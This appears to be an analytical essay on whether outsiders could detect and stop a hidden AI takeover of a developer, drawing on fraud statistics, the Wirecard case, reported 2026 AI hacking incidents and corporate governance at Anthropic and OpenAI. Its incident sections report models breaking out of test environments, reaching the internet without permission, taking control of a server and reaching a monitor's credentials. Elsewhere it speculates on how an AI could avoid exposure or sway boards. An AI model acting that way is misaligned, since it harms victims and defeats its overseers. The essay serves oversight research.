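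People with a formal duty to look for fraud found just over 35% of the cases, according to the NBER research summary *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Their share rose to just over half after 2002, when Congress tightened the rules for auditors and executives. Stricter duties therefore seem to help, though other things also changed after the scandals of those years.

Employees were good at exposing fraud because they could see what was going on, but many suffered for speaking up. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Money made employees more likely to speak up. In health care, where someone who reports fraud against the government can collect part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI developers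 from punishment but doesn't reward them.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, studies fraud that people commit against their own employers. Every two years it asks its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries, with a median loss of $145,000. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, more than three times as many as any other method. Over half the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. External auditors found only 3% of the cases. The median scheme had run for 12 months before anyone discovered it.

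The two studies cover very different frauds, and the second depends on which cases investigators chose to describe. Yet in both, employees made roughly a fifth of the discoveries, and external auditors made fewer than most people would probably expect.

### How long a scheme stays hidden

Suppose that half of all concealed schemes surface within 12 months, and that a hidden scheme is equally likely to surface in any month. The share that surfaces within t months is then

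1 − (1/2)^(t/12)

For three months, this is 1 − 0.84, or about 16%. If an AI needed three months to spread beyond its developer, outsiders would notice roughly one takeover in six before it was too late, and in some of those cases they would have only days left to act.

Even 16% is too optimistic, because the 12-month figure comes only from frauds that somebody caught. A fraud that began ten years ago and is still running isn't in the data, and there could be many like it. The shares in the previous section have the same problem, since a study of detected frauds can't show whether auditors are especially bad at finding the ones that stay hidden.

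*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The estimate is based on the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that had published false accounts. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old books closely, and investors and journalists were suspicious of those companies too. If this scrutiny exposed nearly all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, and those clients were about as honest as other companies, then the lower rate of detected fraud elsewhere shows how much usually goes undetected.

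In the example, that means about 5% of all schemes would surface within three months. This figure is rough because it combines the timing of ordinary workplace fraud with the detection rate for large listed companies, and it could easily be off by a factor of two. But it is a better estimate of the odds than 16%.

The assumption that schemes surface at a steady rate is also doubtful. Accounting frauds tend to grow, because executives who invent profits one year must invent more the next to show any growth. Larger frauds are harder to hide, so with the same 12-month median, fewer schemes would surface in the first three months than a steady rate implies. An AI that did its work well and diverted a constant amount of computing power would have no growing shortfall to hide, so it might avoid one of the usual causes of exposure.

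### Wirecard

Wirecard was a payments company near Munich that joined Germany's main share index in 2018, when investors valued it at more than €20 billion. It said much of its profit came from partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that handled payments on its behalf, but most of that business appears never to have existed.

Dan McCrum, a reporter at the *Financial Times*, began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. Early the next year, two short sellers published a report accusing people at the company of fraud and money laundering. Wirecard denied everything, and its share price recovered.

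The best evidence came from inside the company. In 2018 Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, started an investigation after a colleague told him about suspicious transactions. Senior managers took control of the investigation, and Gill soon lost his job. His mother contacted a journalist, and his documents reached the *Financial Times*, which began publishing stories based on them in January 2019. Its reporters also went to see some of the company's partners, and found a family home at the address in the Philippines where one was supposed to have its business.

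Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, suspected that the critics were manipulating the market. In February 2019 it banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters. The auditor, EY, approved the 2018 accounts, as it had those of earlier years.

More damaging stories followed, and in October 2019 Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify whether much of the partner business was real. In June, two Philippine banks told EY that documents showing €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash were false. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

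Some outsiders had therefore noticed the problem five years before the company fell, but they had no power to stop it, and those who did kept accepting the company's explanations. As at Silicon Valley Bank, noticing the problem (N) took much less time than forcing a halt (H).

Wirecard's fraud came to light when somebody asked the banks about the cash. According to the *Financial Times*, its auditor, EY, had gone three years without checking directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held large amounts of it, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on the developer's own computing records instead of asking its cloud provider.

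Short sellers might also be less useful in exposing an AI-dominated developer than they were with Wirecard. Wirecard's profits were false, which gave them something to find. An AI-dominated developer could have real customers and revenue, so anyone who bet against it might lose money.

### The AI break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into outside companies' systems during tests of their hacking abilities. The developers had not intended these break-ins, and most went unnoticed for weeks or months. The incidents were serious, though none was a takeover of a developer.

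| Developer | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | July 9–13 | Hugging Face, the victim | July 20 | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | September |
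| Meta | May | Apparently Irregular, a testing firm | Late July | August 5 |
| Google | May | Apparently Irregular | Late July | September 18 |

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that around May 26 one of its teams saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline and fixed some of the weaknesses, and hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

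Hugging Face's own security systems, which use AI to sort through warnings, detected the attack. The company later published a timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises. The timeline runs from July 9 to July 13, when the security team cut off network access. When the company disclosed the attack on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still didn't know which model was responsible.

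OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI received another internal alert about activity on its own network, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. On July 20, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that an OpenAI server's name had appeared in its own investigation.

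The first public account, OpenAI's statement of July 21, was more flattering to the company. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fits the alert of July 19, but the technical report shows that OpenAI needed the victim's evidence to understand what its agents had done. Hugging Face had the server name, so it might have identified OpenAI without the company's help, though that could have taken longer.

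OpenAI needed more than a week to stop the models, even though its managers wanted them off and met no resistance. Its staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on July 29 they shut down another, little-used version that they had missed.

### One discovery led to the others

A public disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic started the review on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

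All three breaches happened in test environments run by Irregular, which had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic's review. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told other developers about similar breaches in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular probably checked its other clients' tests because of what Anthropic had found. If so, nearly everything the public learned that summer can be traced to one victim that kept good security logs.

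Irregular said that the breaches all four developers had disclosed were part of the same issue. In OpenAI's case, this must refer to incidents other than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents in that attack had broken out of an environment that OpenAI ran itself. Constantin argues that a fault at one supplier is different from four companies independently losing control of their models. That is fair, but it doesn't make the delays look any better. Four of the world's richest technology companies relied on the same firm's assurance that its tests were sealed, and apparently none of them checked for months.

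Meta confirmed its case on August 5 and promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who was "taken aback by how long it took them" to detect the behaviour and surprised that the developers had not been watching their models in real time.

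Google waited the longest to speak publicly. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but the public heard only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the break-ins in September, about seven weeks after Irregular had told Google. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had believed public disclosure was not required. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google said the model stopped each time it identified a target as real, and that the affected companies had been told. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had already asked for federal rules on disclosing such incidents.

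Government testers found another case. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute reported this on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute was running the test and had its own records, so it didn't have to wait for the developer to tell it.

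### What Anthropic missed

The fourth incident in Anthropic's own tests was a January break-in involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July review used an AI agent to search the records, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August, about seven months after the break-in, while gathering material for METR's outside investigation.

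*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes the much wider search that followed. It covered about 481 million records of model activity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is decent evidence that no similar cases remain, particularly because the search recovered the ones Anthropic already knew about. The evidence would be much weaker if Claude had reasons to hide something, since the final review depended on Claude.

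Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it thought that Claude had been ignoring evidence to the contrary, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published first accounts that looked too generous after further investigation. A state that receives an incident report within 15 days would probably be reading such a first account.

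When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, one type that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal anything in any of the four cases. The models had left full records, and some runs lasted more than 30 hours, but nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents until the company looked for them.

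### Accomplices and traces

A fraud run by people is vulnerable to exposure because they want different things. One of them may report it for a reward, out of resentment over a lost promotion, or out of guilt. Copies of a single misaligned model would mostly have the same goals, and a copy would get no legal reward for reporting the others. If the AI had deceived the managers, no human employee would know enough to give a useful tip.

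Losing employees as a source would affect more than the fifth of cases they expose directly, because journalists and short sellers often build on what insiders tell them, as the *Financial Times* did with Gill's documents. But staff can notice odd behaviour without understanding it. One of OpenAI's teams saw the message board in May, two months before the company realised what its agents were capable of. An employee in the same position at a captured developer could raise the alarm, if she could find someone who took her warning seriously and didn't ask the AI to investigate it.

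The break-ins also left evidence on other people's machines, where an AI inside its developer could not secretly edit it. This is the most encouraging fact for outside checks in any of these cases. Hugging Face reconstructed what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Outside investigators of a developer may also need to run a model on their own computers, to avoid handing the evidence to the company under suspicion.

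Evidence on an outside machine helps only if somebody looks at it. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. In another incident, PyPI, the public library of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude published it. That stopped the package from spreading further, but the developer didn't learn that its model was responsible until it searched its own records. Most of the 2026 cases came to light through such records, held by the developer or its testing firm. If an AI had taken over the developer, it could alter the company's copy, so the testing firm's copy would be far more valuable.

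Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents inside OpenAI could also read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials from the security tool that was monitoring the agents. There is no indication that they used those credentials to disable the tool, but a more patient system might have done so before trying anything else.

Hugging Face cut off its attackers within about five days, while a typical workplace fraud lasts 12 months. But those five days are counted from the first act against an outside company, whereas N is counted from when people lose control of the AI. An AI could spend months inside its developer before it touched anyone else's systems. If it then rented servers through human allies, as in Karnofsky's story, the servers' owners would see only a new customer who paid on time.

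## What boards and shareholders can do

If somebody found good evidence that an AI had taken over its developer, the board of directors could act faster than any other outside check. Unlike the California officials who receive SB 53 reports, the board can order the company to shut down a model the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs most of what their directors and shareholders can do.

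### The board's powers

Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, cancel a project, close a data centre or hire outside investigators at the company's expense. These decisions usually need only a majority vote at a meeting, which can be held by phone at short notice. Each director can also inspect any company records relevant to their duties, which would include server logs, and can ask a court to enforce that right. In principle, H, the time needed to force a halt, could be a few hours.

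Every director must be human, and directors cannot let anyone else cast their votes. An AI therefore can't sit on a board, but it could still influence the board's decisions by drafting the papers that directors read before each meeting and answering their questions afterwards. Most non-executive directors also have other jobs. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither has a background in AI research, so they would presumably rely on staff to explain what the company's models were doing.

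A board's usual remedy is to dismiss managers, and it could replace any who had gone along with a takeover. But if managers had already lost control, a new chief executive would be just as powerless, and the board would need a way other than the company's email to contact whoever could disconnect the machines.

### The duty of oversight

Directors also have a legal duty to monitor the company for problems. This duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had agreed to pay about $250 million over accusations that it paid doctors for referrals. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. In 2006, Delaware's Supreme Court said directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any such system or by knowingly ignoring its warnings.

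Judges dismissed nearly all of these suits until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell after listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people. Managers had seen positive tests for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the tests. Two years later, a judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

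Control of its models is as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, so its directors would be taking a legal risk if they had no way of hearing about models that misbehaved. But the duty only requires directors to act in good faith, even if their oversight fails. Directors who set up a committee, read its reports and believed them would have met that duty, even if an AI had written the reports. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them.

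The duty would matter more if the directors had been warned and chose not to act, because they could then owe damages personally. Since 2023, Delaware's courts have applied the duty to executives as well. A judge would rule on the directors' conduct long after the takeover, so the duty can help only by making them more careful beforehand.

### What shareholders can see

Shareholders cannot give orders to a company's staff. They elect directors, usually once a year, and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. Unless the company's rules let them call a special meeting, they have to wait for the annual one. A Delaware court can order a meeting if the company has gone 13 months without one, but that is far too slow for a takeover that might spread within weeks.

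An investor who suspects wrongdoing can ask to inspect the company's records, but must first show a credible basis for the suspicion. In March 2025, Delaware passed SB 21, which narrowed this right. Investors can now usually see only a fixed list of formal documents, such as board minutes, the papers that directors received and three years of financial statements. Judges used to have more freedom, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court let an investor in the software company Palantir see emails because the company had dealt with the disputed matter by email. To see such emails today, an investor would normally have to prove a compelling need for those specific records with clear and convincing evidence.

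SB 21 would probably not have stopped the Blue Bell case, because the evidence was gaps in the board's minutes. It would be a much bigger obstacle in a hidden takeover, where the evidence would be in server logs that no director had asked for. An investor who won access to company records would mostly see the same reassuring papers as the board.

Shareholders can also sue. When directors have failed in their duties, a shareholder generally sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must normally show that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can challenge how its directors have balanced profit against its public purpose. At a listed company, owning $2 million of shares (about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83) is enough to bring such a case. People who own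 no shares cannot bring one, even if the public purpose was meant to protect them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The clearest test of a board's power over an AI developer took place at OpenAI in 2023 and lasted four days. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial company, and the company's investors had no vote on who sat on the non-profit's board. The six directors were the chief executive, Sam Altman, two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company.

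On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Many had a financial stake as well as loyalty to Altman, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever himself signed the letter. On November 21 the company agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

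People still disagree about why the board acted. An independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the directors apparently acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it.

The directors themselves complained of being poorly informed. Helen Toner, an outside director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Gioino reports that former board members testified in 2026 about being misled by Altman. Much of the evidence the board relied on came from two senior insiders. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, and that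 most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

OpenAI's board had complete legal authority over the company but still needed the chief executive's colleagues to tell it whether he was being honest. In a hidden AI takeover, with no insider to supply evidence such as screenshots, the directors would have to examine the company's records themselves or send in their own investigator.

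Altman returned because the board lacked leverage. The four directors had evidence they found convincing and the votes to act on it, but OpenAI was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. The board also explained its decision very poorly. Employees might well have supported the directors if they had seen proof that an AI was working against them, so the revolt is better evidence of how staff react to a dispute over one man's honesty than of how they would react to an AI takeover.

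A developer whose AI agents did nearly all the work would also depend less on its employees, so its board could more easily survive a walkout. But the company would depend on the agents instead, and shutting them down might destroy most of its value. Investors, including employees who owned shares, would have a strong reason to demand more proof before a shutdown. In 2023 OpenAI's directors could at least undo their decision by rehiring Altman, but a board that halted its agents on weak evidence might be unable to win back the customers and contracts lost in the meantime.

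### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic designed its structure so that investors could not easily force its directors to put profit first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
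| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A joint company of the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon and Google, two of the company's largest outside investors, together own about 28% of its stock, but all of their shares are Class N, so they have no say in either election.

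Ordinary shareholders cannot elect even one of the remaining three directors. Let A be the number of votes that all Class A shares carry, and F the number that the founders' share carries. F must be 50.1% of the total, so

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

If Class A holders cast 1,000 votes for their own candidate, the founders use their share to cast about 1,004 for somebody else. The founders win each of the three seats by this margin, and by more if any Class A holders don't vote. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't help, because the founders' votes increase along with the Class A votes.

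Class A holders could elect a director if they united and Anthropic used cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. With three seats to fill, a group would need just over a quarter of the votes to be sure of one seat. But Delaware companies use this method only if their charters provide for it, and Anthropic has warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

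The public also owns only part of Class A. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its offering for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.68 billion together, so they could outvote everyone who bought in the offering without using their special share.

Ordinary shareholders, who hold Class A stock, decide the result if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes are then split in the same proportions as theirs. This could matter if an AI had taken over the company, since some founders might believe the evidence while others did not. But the vote would still take place at a shareholders' meeting, and the company might not hold one for months.

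The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, which could take decades. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can also name confidential, ranked successors. Once the share has gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Shareholders could then compete for the seats the trust doesn't fill, but winning them all might take three annual meetings.

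### Who can overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic went public. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

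Accounts of who can override these trustees changed during 2026. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter called this a "kill switch" for investors and said its full details were not public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 7, 2026), loops found no such power in the company's charter and assumed that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed.

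Under the October filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees can instead overrule the trust together. This fits Business Standard's September report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employees would get special shares to break ties on some corporate issues. Outside investors appear to have lost the ability to remove the trustees by themselves, because they hold less than half of the general vote and could not reach even a simple majority without the founders, let alone a large one. They could still remove the trustees alone only if the trust agreement counted shares in some other way.

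The trust also has less control over one of its four board seats. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of director for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, and this exemption allows Amodei to sit on the committee while she is an executive.

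The trust therefore controls three seats securely, the founders control three, and the seventh may depend on employees. In late October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, as Jay Kreps had resigned in May and had not been replaced. If the trust's three directors had wanted to halt the company and the other three had opposed it, the vote would have been tied. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on dismissing him.

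The trustees can't order a halt themselves, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the directors refused to act, at least three of the four trustees would have to agree to replace some of them, and find people willing to join a board during a crisis. The new directors would then have to win a vote and get managers to obey. The trustees would surely move faster in an emergency than they did in replacing Kreps, but each of these steps would lengthen H.

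How well this works depends on the managers. If they suspected a takeover but wanted to carry on, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and employees with valuable shares might agree. If the AI had deceived everyone at the company, founders and employees could vote in good faith to remove trustees who seemed to be panicking. But employees might also be the first to notice something wrong, and a vote would let them support the trust against their managers.

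### OpenAI's foundation, Meta and Google

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. This gives the foundation more power than Anthropic's trust has, because no other shareholder can fill a board seat against its wishes. Under an agreement with California's attorney general that Stokel-Walker describes, the foundation's safety committee can also stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

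However, the committee's power over releases does not clearly cover a model that the company uses only internally. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. The foundation could still replace the whole board if it learned of a takeover.

Nearly every director of OpenAI's foundation also sits on the company's board, so one set of misleading reports could deceive both boards. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, whose account of how people could lose control of AI appears earlier. Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He is unusually likely to ask whether a good record means anything, but to judge that,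 he would still need records that the AI had not altered.

Founders have more direct control at Meta and Google. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Google's parent, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither company has a trust or foundation that can appoint directors against the founders' wishes. Meta could halt very quickly if Zuckerberg became convinced that its AI was misaligned, since he runs the company and nobody could outvote him. If the AI had convinced him that nothing was wrong, the other directors could still vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

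### Whether guardians defeat their own aims

Fried and Reiter doubt that people like Anthropic's trustees will protect the public. They call such trustees "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, since the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, hurting both investors and their own mission.

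Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever kept control of operations and finance but agreed to an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. For about 20 years, they settled disagreements in private. In July 2021, the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

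Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company lost their seats, he kept his job, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement, at least as they knew it in May, which let investors dismiss guardians who went too far. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

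Two failures are not much evidence, and the Ben & Jerry's dispute differs from a takeover because Unilever wanted the sales that the directors were trying to stop. Few investors would want to own a company that an AI had captured, so trustees and investors would be more likely to disagree about whether a takeover had happened than about whether to stop one. But a failed attempt could make things worse, because the most worried directors might lose their seats, as they did at OpenAI, and the AI would learn which of its actions had made them suspicious.

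Others want trustees to have more protection from investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company kept trustees free of any financial interest so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders'. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that this independence may mean little if stockholders can change the trust without its consent. According to Snappr's *Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis*, the entrepreneur Eric Ries argues that investors gradually wear down a company's founding principles, and he wants AI companies to set up other kinds of oversight before that pressure grows too strong.

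Fried's description of the kill switch to Gioino supports these critics. He expects guardians to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans, because the guardians don't want to lose their positions. That is reassuring if the guardians are being reckless. However, guardians with real but incomplete evidence of a takeover might also back off, and wait for proof while the AI spreads. Under the structure in the October filing, guardians would have to worry less about investors and more about the founders and employees they are supposed to oversee.

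*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It blames the parent company's unchecked power over its subsidiary and calls for stronger legal protection for companies with a social mission. The facts fit this reading at least as well as Fried and Reiter's. The independent directors could announce a decision, but Unilever controlled the business and could reverse it. OpenAI's directors had far more legal power, but they lost to employees who could take the company's work elsewhere. In both cases the directors failed because someone else controlled what the company needed to operate.

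At an AI-dominated developer, the AI would have that control. Protecting trustees from investors might make them more willing to order a halt, but it would not give them a way to carry it out. To do that, they would need to have made their own arrangements with people outside the company, such as the operators of its data centres, before the AI took over.

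## Whether cutting off money would stop the company

A developer that ignored its board's orders might still have to stop if it ran out of money. Training and running frontier models costs billions of dollars a month. A developer that spends more than it earns has to keep persuading investors to buy shares, lenders to lend and customers to stay. Any of them can refuse without a board vote or a court order, even if they only suspect an AI takeover and could never prove it. In theory, outsiders could therefore stop the company by withholding their money.

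How well this would work depends on how much money the company already has. Anthropic and OpenAI are in very different positions.

### What Anthropic owes

Press reports on Anthropic's October filing gave very different totals for its future spending, mostly on computing. The smallest was $417 billion, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes as future leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the same sum as deals with various providers lasting one to 20 years, and adds $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. Mowshowitz gives a broader total of roughly $800 billion. The amended filing of November 2 listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases combined, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

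These totals overlap, so they can't be added together, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic also may not have to pay all of the money. About $213.8 billion depends on a supplier's own financing, facilities or approvals, or falls under contracts that can end early, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount.

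Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. That amount is much smaller than the total, but it is the most useful figure for estimating how long the company could last.

### How long the money would last

A company's runway is the time until its money runs out:

months of runway = money available ÷ (monthly costs − monthly revenue)

Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Mowshowitz's figure of $131 billion presumably includes something more. In November Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies. It expected to keep about $117 billion of this after fees, which brings the total to roughly $239 billion.

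The business also roughly pays for itself. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and it spent $482 million on property and equipment. In the third quarter, it reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, but $2.0 billion of its costs were non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

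OpenAI loses far more. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports a third-quarter adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before, on revenue of $10 billion. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay and is not the same as cash spent.

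OpenAI is a private company and does not publish its cash balance, so this estimate is rough. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round, of which $35 billion from Amazon depended on conditions. Its adjusted losses over the next two quarters came to $21 billion. If its cash fell by the same amount, it had about $65 billion to $100 billion left at the end of September, depending mainly on whether Amazon's conditional money had arrived. The estimate leaves out any cash OpenAI held before the round, which would raise it, and spending on equipment, which would lower it.

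| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | About $239 billion | Perhaps $65–100 billion |
| Monthly revenue, third quarter | $5.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Monthly costs, without the non-cash charges above | $5.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Runway if no investor pays in | No limit at these rates | 18–28 months |
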